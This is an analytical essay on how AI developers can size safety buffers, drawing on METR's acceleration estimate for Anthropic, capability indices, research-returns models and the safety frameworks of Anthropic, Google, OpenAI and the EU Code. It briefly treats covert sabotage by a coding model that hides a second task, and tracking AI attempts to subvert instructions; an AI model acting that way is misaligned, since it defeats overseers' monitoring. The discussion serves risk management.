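Task time horizons capture gains from post-training. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a chosen rate, usually 50%. Chan and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 post about the same data, estimates that it grew roughly threefold a year before 2024 and has grown roughly tenfold a year since. Its author expects growth to slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending. Developers can scale up a training stage very quickly only while it is cheap.

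The measure is least precise for the newest models, which matter most to the margin. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks available. That range spans nearly four doublings of task length, or about eleven months of progress at the recent pace.

Combined indices spread the measurement over many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, uses a method that psychologists developed for exams, item response theory. It gives every model an ability $\theta$ and every benchmark a difficulty $d$, and fits them so that the expected score is

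$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - d)}},$$

where $a$ describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. This puts all models on one scale even if no two of them took the same tests. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

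An index fails when its benchmarks become too easy. Under the formula, a model whose ability is far above a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score close to 100%, and further improvement barely changes it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that tests meant to stay difficult for years now reach this point within months. An index therefore needs a steady supply of harder tests, which tend to be tasks with clear answers because those are easiest to score.

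None of these scales is measured in doublings of effective compute, so a developer has to work out the conversion from its own past models. It should also check that the scale covers the abilities that set its failure point. The invented developer's nearest failure point is covert sabotage by a model that writes code. A model could get much better at hiding a second task through post-training alone, with no change in perplexity, so the developer would do better with a time horizon or an index that includes long coding tasks. Anthropic prefers to compare progress on several measures at once.

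### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR, an outside evaluator, tried to measure the pace of AI R&D at Anthropic and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Bot Mutiny's detailed account, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), says that the work lasted eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and took the time of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees. The team held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied internal figures for benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

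METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate readers can inspect is based on the AECI. The table gives METR's figures and what each would mean for the invented developer, which originally covered two doublings of effective compute every six months. The comparison assumes that index scores rise in step with those doublings.

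| METR's estimate | Pace relative to the baseline | Doublings in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 3.8 (3.0 to 5.6) |
| The same under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 2.2 to 5.8 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising | about 4, with 2.6 or 6 unsurprising |

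In half a year, the developer would use up its whole gross margin of six doublings at the top of METR's range, and less than half of that margin at the bottom. This range comes from a team with unusually good access, so an outsider should probably allow one at least as wide.

The figure is lower with all developers included, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model, raises the opposite worry, that the company may optimise more heavily for its internal tests and so inflate its scores on them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that adding recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone with access only to public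 models could have seen steady progress apart from a single jump at Mythos.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

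The cause of the acceleration is more disputed than its pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thinks other factors influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Tadepalli thinks 80% is too high, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that compute then produces some of the gain. In Greenblatt's formula, if labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain in doublings. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%, in line with Tadepalli's figure of less than half. His argument is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, since compute for experiments is separate from compute for training runs.

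In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI labour is needed to explain the change. On Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Because each company sped up once, by about the same factor, Anthropic's acceleration may be the same advance in reasoning training arriving later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lends this some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's guess rests partly on evidence outsiders cannot check, so the public record cannot rule out nostalgebraist's explanation.

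The cause of the faster pace matters for the hypothetical developer's plans for next year, but not for its buffer today, because it is using up its margin at the same speed whatever the cause. If the cause was a new training method, the faster pace may hold steady or fade. If research compute drove much of it, the developer can use its own spending plans to help forecast the pace. If AI labour is the main cause, each better model may bring the next one sooner.

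### Returns to research effort

Whether AI labour can keep speeding itself up depends on what economists call the returns to research effort, $r$. New ideas tend to get harder to find, so a field needs more and more research to keep progressing at the same rate. But once AI does all the research, better AI also supplies more research labour, and $r$ indicates which effect is stronger.

Chan and colleagues describe the growth of software quality with

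$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda},$$

where $A$ now stands for software quality in general, $E$ is effective research labour, $\lambda$ says how much extra labour helps, and $\beta$ says how much harder progress becomes as $A$ rises. Under full automation they assume that $E$ is proportional to $A$, so twice as good software provides twice the labour. The growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, progress accelerates, and since $r = \lambda/\beta$, this is the same as saying that $r$ is above 1.

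For a sense of scale, take a first doubling of 4.5 months and a $\beta$ of 1.01, the average of the estimates that Chan and colleagues use:

| $r$ | What happens under full automation | Months taken by the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Progress slows | 4.5, 6.0, 7.9, 10.4 |
| 1 | The pace stays constant | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 |
| 1.4 | Progress accelerates | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 1.9 |

The last row is close to the average of the historical estimates, from which Chan and colleagues calculate a tenfold increase in pace after about a year and a half. The estimates come from Ho and Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI research and found central values of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes values below 1, where progress slows.

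Weaknesses in the data could bias estimates of $r$ in either direction. Compute was growing fast throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from bigger training runs, which would make $r$ look too high. Most estimates also leave out gains from post-training and better tools, which would make it look too low. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the authors who published in a field, and the count depends on how the field is defined. The assumption that labour grows in proportion to software quality is also doubtful, because many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one.

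Even if $r$ is above 1, other limits could hold progress back. Compute is the most important for a developer with a fixed supply of chips. Software alone might sustain an acceleration if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The limited evidence available suggests it could not if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows which is true at the frontier. Training data could also be a limit, since on current trends the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can generate attempts and learn from whether they succeed, but in biology, learning may have to wait for laboratory results.

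Some tasks may also be hard to automate, and these would take up most of the schedule as other tasks sped up. By the share-of-work formula, if AI did 90% of the work instantly, the remaining 10% done by people would still limit the total speed-up to tenfold. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automation spreads fast enough to overcome such bottlenecks, but they have no data on which tasks will remain. Training runs, some of which take three months or more, also add delays that extra researchers can't easily remove.

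METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Until research is fully automated, $r$ alone does not determine a developer's pace, and a value below 1 would not mean that progress is about to slow, because developers can keep buying compute and hiring people.

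### What a developer should record

Much of this uncertainty comes from missing records. Chan and colleagues say that better estimates of $r$ need data on how companies divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper with the same lead author, proposes metrics that companies could start collecting. The right-hand column below applies them to a safety margin.

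| Indicator | Use in estimating the margin |
|---|---|
| How the company distributes its compute | Separates training growth from research growth |
| Number of researchers, and machines' share of research spending | Shows how far AI labour is replacing human labour |
| How researchers spend their time | Shows which tasks AI has not taken over |
| Tests of AI on research tasks, and trials comparing people with and without AI | Gives a speed-up as well as a share |
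| Staff surveys, split between safety and capability teams | Shows whether mitigations are speeding up as fast as models |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions, and what permissions AI systems have | Shows whether use has outgrown the safety case |
| Errors that reviewers missed, and attempts by AI to subvert its instructions | Tests whether oversight still works |

Chan and colleagues recommend reading these metrics together because no single one tracks automation well. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, the combination is more worrying than either change alone. For the invented developer, it could mean that the failure point is moving closer while the models approach it faster.

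Chan and colleagues regard headcount, the distribution of compute and machines' share of spending as fairly easy to collect, and trials and reviews of past oversight as much harder. Some of the measurement effort should go to comparing how much AI speeds up safety work and capability work. If AI doubles the speed of capability research but barely helps the people building monitors, the safety margin shrinks faster than one would expect from the average speed-up. They think this could well happen, because progress in safety is harder to measure.

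Anthropic and METR had planned to examine part of this balance, the split of Anthropic's compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. Commercial secrecy makes such figures hard to publish, and Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share the sensitive ones only with auditors or key officials. Outsiders could then check the estimate without the company revealing to competitors the details that Anthropic redacted.

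## How large the buffer should be

The first invented developer set aside one doubling of its safety buffer for measurement error as a whole. A more careful estimate separates the elicitation gap from ordinary test error. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test draws out of a model and what the model can do with better prompting, tools or further training. Test error includes such things as the luck of which tasks the test contains. The buffer is then

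$$B = E + M + \frac{I + L}{T}.$$

Here $E$ is the reserve for the elicitation gap and $M$ is the reserve for test error, both in doublings of effective compute. $I$ is the time between tests, $L$ is the lead time and $T$ is the doubling time, all in months. Dividing by $T$ turns months into doublings.

### What the tests miss

Tests tend to understate what a model can do. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse to answer test questions it could answer, and a model allowed one attempt may fail a task it would solve once in ten tries. A developer can estimate part of the gap by running the same test twice on a version of the model without refusal training, first with a standard setup and then with the best methods the developer knows. If the model scores 40% and then 52%, and each doubling of effective compute has added about 12 points to the scores of past models, the better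 methods raise the score about as much as one doubling would.

If the developer uses the higher score from then on, $E$ only has to cover the gains from methods it has not tried. To estimate those gains, it could pay an outside team to try to beat its best score.

The right size for the reserve depends on the harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, allows for others working much harder to draw out a dangerous ability than Google did when testing for it. For automated AI research, Google expects nobody to try much harder than its own staff, so it may also use how much AI is speeding up its own work to judge how close a model is to automating that research. A developer that follows this reasoning would keep a larger $E$ for misuse than for automated research.

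Even a leading developer can leave out basic elicitation methods. Anthropic (2026) admitted, in the October 2024 entry of its public record of safety policy changes, that some of its tests had lacked chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason in writing before it answers, or best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts. It considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. An Anthropic employee, commenting under the online post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, instead called the under-elicitation significant, but said the models were so far below the thresholds that better methods were unlikely to have taken them across. That is a good defence while the gross margin is large, but it weakens with every doubling.

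Test error is easier to calculate. If a model passes a share $p$ of $n$ independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 100 tasks and a score of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about 10 points either way. If the score rises 12 points per doubling, those 10 points equal about 0.8 doublings. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. More tasks won't help if the test measures the wrong thing, for example if it uses written questions about biology when the real obstacle is laboratory skill. The developer can check for such problems by comparing its past estimates with what its models were later found to be able to do.

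### Gains after release

A model can also become more capable after its developer has finished training it, if someone builds better software around it, trains it further on chosen examples, or lets it compute for longer before it answers. To estimate the effect of longer computation, a developer can run its tests at the usual compute budget, then at four and sixteen times that budget, and extend the trend to what a well-funded user could afford. To estimate the effect of better software and further training, the developer can retest an old model every few months with the newest methods. The rise in scores shows how much the model has gained without new pre-training.

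How much to reserve for these gains depends on whether the developer can still change the mitigations. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can add a better filter later, so the buffer has to cover only the gains that arrive between tests and during the lead time. The doubling time already includes these gains if the developer measures its pace using the latest tools. But the developer cannot add a filter to a stolen copy or to a model whose weights it has published. If better tools are equivalent to one doubling a year, a margin of four doublings on a stolen copy would be gone in four years, even if the developer never trained another model.

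Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included "headroom" for the possibility that somebody would make a model dangerous in the months after testing, either by stealing and modifying it or by modifying it through one of Anthropic's own products. It covered methods available to a moderately resourced group. Anthropic gave no figure for the headroom and said that the resulting gains in capability were very difficult to estimate.

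### Time between tests and lead time

The buffer has to cover the interval between tests, plus the time it takes to run them and reach a decision. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic aimed to finish both within about a month. A developer that starts a round of tests every two months and takes a month to finish it and reach a decision could go three months before it decides to act.

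A developer can best estimate lead time from its own records, by comparing the planned and actual dates of past mitigations. Lead time varies widely, because retraining a filter is much quicker than securing a company's computer network against thieves. The public record offers one rough guide. In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) said it was preparing AI Safety Level 3, a stronger set of protections for more dangerous models. Almost thirteen months later, it was still developing the part that guards against misuse. None of its models needed these protections yet, so it might have worked faster under pressure. Still, at one doubling every four months, thirteen months would use up more than three doublings.

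A developer should also plan for a mitigation that takes longer than usual. If past mitigations took between four and nine months, with a median of six, a buffer based on six months will be too small about half the time.

### A worked example

Take a second invented developer. Its current mitigations would fail for a model with 16 times today's effective compute, so its gross margin is $\log_2 16 = 4$ doublings. Effective compute doubles every four months. The developer tests every two months, gets its results within days, and needs six months to build and test a stronger mitigation. It reserves one doubling for the elicitation gap. It measured the gross margin from the low end of its estimate, which already allows for test error, so it sets $M$ to zero. Then

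$$B = 1 + \frac{2}{4} + \frac{6}{4} = 3, \qquad S = 4 - 3 = 1.$$

The spare margin is one doubling, or four months at the current pace. The developer should therefore set its alert threshold at the test score it expects from a model with twice today's effective compute. If it starts on the next mitigation much later than that, it may not finish in time.

Now suppose effective compute doubles every two months instead:

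$$B = 1 + \frac{2}{2} + \frac{6}{2} = 5, \qquad S = 4 - 5 = -1.$$

As with the first developer, the faster pace alone would leave this one a doubling short. A smaller acceleration would still use up the spare margin, which reaches zero when the doubling time falls to about 2.7 months. Both calculations assume a constant pace, so the buffer would have to be even larger if progress accelerated during those eight months.

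At the faster pace, testing every month and halving the elicitation gap would each recover half a doubling. Cutting the lead time from six months to four would recover a whole doubling and bring the spare margin back to zero. One way to shorten the lead time is to start on the next mitigation before tests show it is needed, though some of that work may prove unnecessary.

The result is also sensitive to measurement error. If four doublings had been the developer's central estimate instead of its low one, the developer would also have needed a reserve for test error. A reserve of 0.8 doublings would have reduced the original spare margin from four months to about three and a half weeks.

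### Anthropic's numbers, and why it dropped them

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company that put a number on its buffer and later removed it.

| Version of Anthropic's policy | Schedule | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests after a fourfold rise, or six months of improvements to post-training | No fixed size |
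| 2.2, May 2025 | As in 2.0 | "Headroom", with no figure |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Risk reports every three to six months, with no compute trigger | No figure |

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed two doublings between tests and aimed for a buffer of about 2.6, leaving only 0.6 for everything else. Anthropic could reserve much less than the worked example does because it had committed to pause training if a test triggered before the stronger protections were ready. A developer that really stops doesn't need to reserve anything for progress during the lead time. Anthropic also handled part of the elicitation gap separately, by counting a model as dangerous if further work could make it so for less than 1% of its training cost.

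Anthropic said it chose a sixfold buffer, larger than the fourfold test interval, so that training could continue safely while tests ran. This reason supports a buffer of more than fourfold but doesn't show that sixfold was enough. Anthropic expected that more dangerous models might need tests after every doubling, or a larger buffer to allow for improvements in post-training.

A year later, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. Its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It also reported finishing one round of tests three days late. At one doubling every four months, three days is about a fortieth of a doubling, so the delay mattered much less than the lack of a buffer estimate.

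Version 2.0 dropped both the sixfold buffer and the 1% rule. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), specific methods could go out of date, and the science of testing was not mature enough to say precisely how large a buffer should be. Anthropic also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six because teams had been putting frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. At one doubling every four months, the extra three months allow another 0.75 doublings of progress between tests, so the longer interval is worthwhile only if better testing shrinks the elicitation gap and test error by at least that much.

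Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic also had to forecast informally how much test results might improve before the next full round of testing. If a model was only just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. The advantage of this approach over a fixed multiple is that weaker evidence leads to earlier action. Its weakness is that the company itself judges what counts as "far enough".

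The calendar trigger also accounted for gains from fine-tuning and tools after pre-training. Anthropic tracked effective compute during pre-training but had no good measure of these later gains, so it counted them in months. The post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticised the rule's wording, under which Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months had passed. It argued that Anthropic should have promised a full assessment at least every six months.

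Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in version 3.0, in February 2026. By version 3.4, it still published capability thresholds and assessed its models against them, but it had dropped the fourfold trigger. The interval of three to six months now applies to published risk reports, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models, though Anthropic can test more often than it reports. It has also stopped promising to pause regardless of what its competitors do, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. This affects the size of the buffer, because a company that may keep training while it builds a mitigation needs a buffer that covers the whole time the work takes, which the 2023 buffer did not need to cover.

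Version 3.4 still uses effective compute to measure the speed of AI progress. One of Anthropic's thresholds for automated research concerns a doubling of that speed. As an illustration, Anthropic supposes that effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so twice that rate would mean about 81-fold growth. Effective compute would then double about every 1.9 months instead of every 3.8, almost the same change as in the worked example. An acceleration that met this part of the threshold would therefore also be enough to turn a comfortable buffer into a shortfall.

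### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's policy, now published as Google's, nearly describes how to size a buffer but gives no size. Under version 3.1 (April 17, 2026), Google uses "early warning evaluations" to judge how near a model is to a critical capability level, its name for a capability threshold. It sets alert thresholds to show when a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. Google says it may test more often or move the alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that its "safety buffer is no longer adequate".

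Google may also loosen an alert threshold if a model sets it off but Google judges the model to be still far from the critical level and its risks acceptable. That is sensible when the original threshold was too cautious. But unless Google publishes the size of the buffer, outsiders can't distinguish a correction from a gradual loss of margin.

Google schedules full assessments mainly around releases. It carries one out before a new frontier model's first external deployment, with exceptions for low-risk cases such as small groups of trusted testers. It checks later versions for large gains when a post-training run ends. Version 3.1 also added "tracked capability levels", which mark significant risks that may appear below the critical levels, so Google can act earlier. However, Google may choose mitigations only when a model reaches a level, because it can't always tell in advance which will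 be suitable. If it has to start designing a mitigation then, the lead time will be longer than if one were ready to install.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". As METR quotes it, OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High, and during development if a model reaches Critical. In biology, a model at High can help a novice create a known threat, while one at Critical can, among other things, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. When a model reaches High, OpenAI has some warning that Critical may follow, but these descriptions do not indicate how many doublings separate the two. OpenAI has sometimes described the distance to a threshold in words, as when it said that versions of its deep research model without mitigations were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping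 novices create known biological threats. That warning is useful, but it does not provide a number from which to subtract a lead time.

Of the twelve company policies METR compared in December 2025, nine addressed how often to test and seven addressed drawing out a model's full capabilities. A company that does neither has no basis for estimating $I$ or $E$.

### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of its *Safety & Security Chapter*. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, gives August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them.

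Companies that sign the Code agree to include an "appropriate" safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The Code sets no minimum size, but the margin must account for three sources of uncertainty. The first is change in the risk itself, such as capability gains after the assessment. This corresponds to progress between tests and during the lead time. The second is weakness in the assessment, including under-elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments. This corresponds to $E$ and $M$. The third is that mitigations may turn out weaker than expected because somebody circumvents or disables them. In the worked example, this would bring the failure point nearer and reduce the gross margin, so a developer should allow for it when choosing the low end of its estimate.

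Signatories also divide each main risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. For each risk, they estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached, and they have to explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, and it can draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies. For instance, if the next tier were two doublings away and each doubling took two to four months, the estimate would be four to eight months.

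Of these rules, this comes closest to requiring a projected margin, but it measures the distance to a tier, which may come before or after the point where safeguards fail. Whether the margin is large enough also depends on how long a company needs to install its next mitigation. Four to eight months is plenty if installation takes two months, but too little if it takes a year. The Code requires a general description of the mitigations for each tier, so a regulator could reasonably ask how long each would take to build.

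Before putting a model on the market, a company also has to give the EU's AI Office the details of its safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its case for going ahead would fail. If it can foresee that risks will soon become unacceptable, it has to act before proceeding, even if they are acceptable today. These reports go to the AI Office, so a company can comply without publishing its numbers. METR (2025) published a sample framework in August 2025 to help companies draft policies under the Code, including a section on estimated timelines to higher tiers. METR did not necessarily consider the document ideal.

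### Whether companies should show their working

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the same twelve policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest, at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues argue that without such basic inputs, companies may be unable to show that their thresholds are in the right place.

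The Future of Life Institute makes a similar complaint about individual companies. Its comparison finds that Anthropic and OpenAI do not explain how they defined their capability thresholds, and that Google DeepMind leaves out the details of the analysis behind its own. These criticisms concern thresholds and risk limits, but they apply equally to buffers, because outsiders can't judge whether a buffer is large enough if the company hasn't explained how it chose the level of danger from which it measures the buffer.

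Anthropic's changelog gives the best argument against specifying a precise buffer, which is that it would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. The company's 2023 policy specified a sixfold buffer, but in one area nobody had designed the tests to establish it, so a reader who trusted the number would have been misled. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They note that a California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a legal reason for caution, because a promise of a sixfold buffer gives a court something definite to check, unlike a promise of an "appropriate" one.

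The reply is a convincing argument against giving a single number, but a much weaker one against giving a range with its assumptions stated. Suppose the second invented developer knows only that its elicitation gap is between 0.5 and 2 doublings, its lead time between four and nine months, and the doubling time between two and four months. If it tests every two months, its buffer should be between 2 and 7.5 doublings. That range is imprecise but still useful. The developer's gross margin of four doublings falls inside it, so the developer cannot tell whether it has any margin to spare, and its managers and regulators ought to know that.

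The range also shows which uncertainties to work on. In the original example, halving the doubling time adds two doublings to the buffer, while raising the elicitation reserve from 0.5 to 2 adds 1.5. A company can fairly blame immature testing science for not knowing the elicitation gap, but it sets its own test schedule, can look up how long its past mitigations took, and has better data than anyone on how fast its models are improving.

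Whoever sets an alert threshold also chooses a buffer, even if no one calculates it, because the threshold determines how early the warning will come. In 2024, Anthropic could reasonably say that rough predictions posed little risk, and it added that quantitative ones might become necessary later. By February 2026, it found it increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated research, and said that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. Companies have a fair reason to keep some inputs to the calculation from competitors, since a figure for the pace of progress can reveal a good deal about their methods. They could give the full calculation to a regulator or an outside evaluator and publish the range.

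## Projecting the margin forward

A developer that knows its margin today also needs to know how much will be left when its next model, or its next mitigation, is ready. Let $v$ be the pace of progress and $f$ the speed at which the failure point moves, both in doublings of effective compute per month. The gross margin then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = f(t) - v(t),$$

and after $t$ months it is

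$$G(t) = G(0) + \int_0^t \left[f(u) - v(u)\right] du.$$

If the two speeds are equal, the margin stays constant however fast models improve. If attackers defeat mitigations faster than the developer repairs them, $f$ is negative. Subtracting the buffer from $G(t)$ gives the projected margin. The equation is simple, but choosing $v$ and $f$ for future months is hard.

### How long three doublings last

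The second invented developer has a gross margin of four doublings and reserves one for the elicitation gap, leaving three. At one doubling every four months, those three last 12 months. The wait between tests and the lead time take up eight of those months, leaving four to spare, as before.

That assumes a constant pace. Suppose instead that the pace starts at a quarter of a doubling per month and itself doubles every $D$ months. The progress made after $t$ months is then

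$$\int_0^t \frac{1}{4}\,2^{u/D}\,du = \frac{D}{4\ln 2}\left(2^{t/D} - 1\right).$$

Setting this equal to three doublings and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = D \log_2\left(1 + \frac{12 \ln 2}{D}\right).$$

The three doublings last 9.1 months if the pace doubles every year, and 7.5 months if it doubles every six months. The last column of the table includes the effect of improving mitigations, which move the failure point out by one doubling every eight months.

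| Pace of progress | Three doublings last | Spare time after subtracting 8 months | Three doublings last with better mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doubling every 4 months throughout | 12 months | 4 months | 24 months |
| The same at first, with speed doubling every year | 9.1 months | 1.1 months | 12.5 months |
| The same at first, with speed doubling every 6 months | 7.5 months | −0.5 months | 9.3 months |
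| One doubling every 2 months already | 6 months | −2 months | 8 months |

Subtracting the eight months at the end also accounts for the growing buffer. In the second row, those last eight months use up 2.7 doublings, compared with two at today's pace.

The assumption in the second row is not extreme. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled from its level before October 2025, and Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

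Better mitigations help most when progress is steady. In the first row, they offset half of each month's progress, so 12 months become 24. If the pace doubles every year, the same work adds only a little over three months, because it offsets a shrinking share of each month's progress. Assuming that mitigations improve smoothly also makes these estimates optimistic, since a real mitigation adds nothing until it works.

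The developer can assign probabilities to these cases. Suppose it gives the four rows 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and assumes mitigations won't improve. It then has a 70% chance of having some spare time today and a 40% chance of still having some in three months.

### Extending a trend

The simplest way to estimate $v$ is to plot past results and extend the line. Forecasters often use METR's time horizons for this, because the length of tasks that models can complete has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations of recent trends, which suggest that AI systems will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

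This method assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue, and that the test will measure future models as well as it measured earlier ones. The forecaster also has to choose a start date for the trend. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which updated its set of tasks, the length of tasks that models can complete doubles about every 197 days over the whole record, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. Over a year, the first rate implies 3.6-fold growth and the second nearly sevenfold. METR's previous set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days for the recent period, so the choice of tasks also affects the trend.

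A trend does not show why models are improving, so a developer cannot adjust it for a change in its own plans, such as a cut in its compute budget.

### Fitting capability to compute

A developer can instead train a series of smaller models, measure how their abilities rise with compute, and extend the curve to the size it plans to build. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for developers still behind the frontier, makes such forecasts part of the decision to train. The developer fits curves to its test scores and estimates how much compute a model would need to cross each threshold. Before enlarging its leading model, it writes a safety case showing that the next increase in scale will not take the model past a hazardous threshold without the necessary mitigations. A third party must approve the case, and the developer halts training at the limit set in it.

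The best public test of the method concerns time horizons. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. For some of the 30 data points they ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and for the rest they inferred time horizons from benchmark scores. After they allowed each family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope on logarithmic scales explained 91% of the remaining variation. Correcting for an imbalance between model size and training data raised this to 95%.

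The fit held over about four orders of magnitude of compute, or 13 doublings. But the trend levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider evidence from two families decisive. The method also assumes that the developer will train its large model in much the same way as the small ones. It cannot forecast an ability if none of the small models shows any trace of it.

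Whitfill and colleagues put the slope at about 0.45, so each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by $2^{0.45}$, or 1.37. Three doublings multiply it by about 2.6. If the invented developer's model can handle ten-hour tasks today, the developer will have used up its three remaining doublings by the time the model can handle 26-hour tasks. At this slope, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans about eight doublings of effective compute, twice the developer's gross margin, so a developer could lose its whole margin without a clear change in the measured time horizon. Small models are much easier to measure precisely, which is a good reason to fit the curve on them.

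Whitfill and colleagues also use compute to forecast algorithmic efficiency. They use Chan and colleagues' research equation, with experiment compute as the only research input. When that compute grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast, with $\lambda$ and $\beta$ defined as before. If training and experiment compute grow together, time horizons grow in proportion to both. Halving compute growth then halves time horizon growth. Adding human researchers to the equation changes that reduction only from 50% to about 45%.

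Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. This effect matters for a developer whose chip supply is about to tighten. But Whitfill and colleagues state that their assumption rules out AI labour speeding up research by itself. METR now guesses that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration, so the assumption already looks doubtful.

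### Simulating the feedback

In a simulation, $v$ can depend on the models themselves, since better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The AI Futures Project has built such a simulation, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the version used in August. It forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

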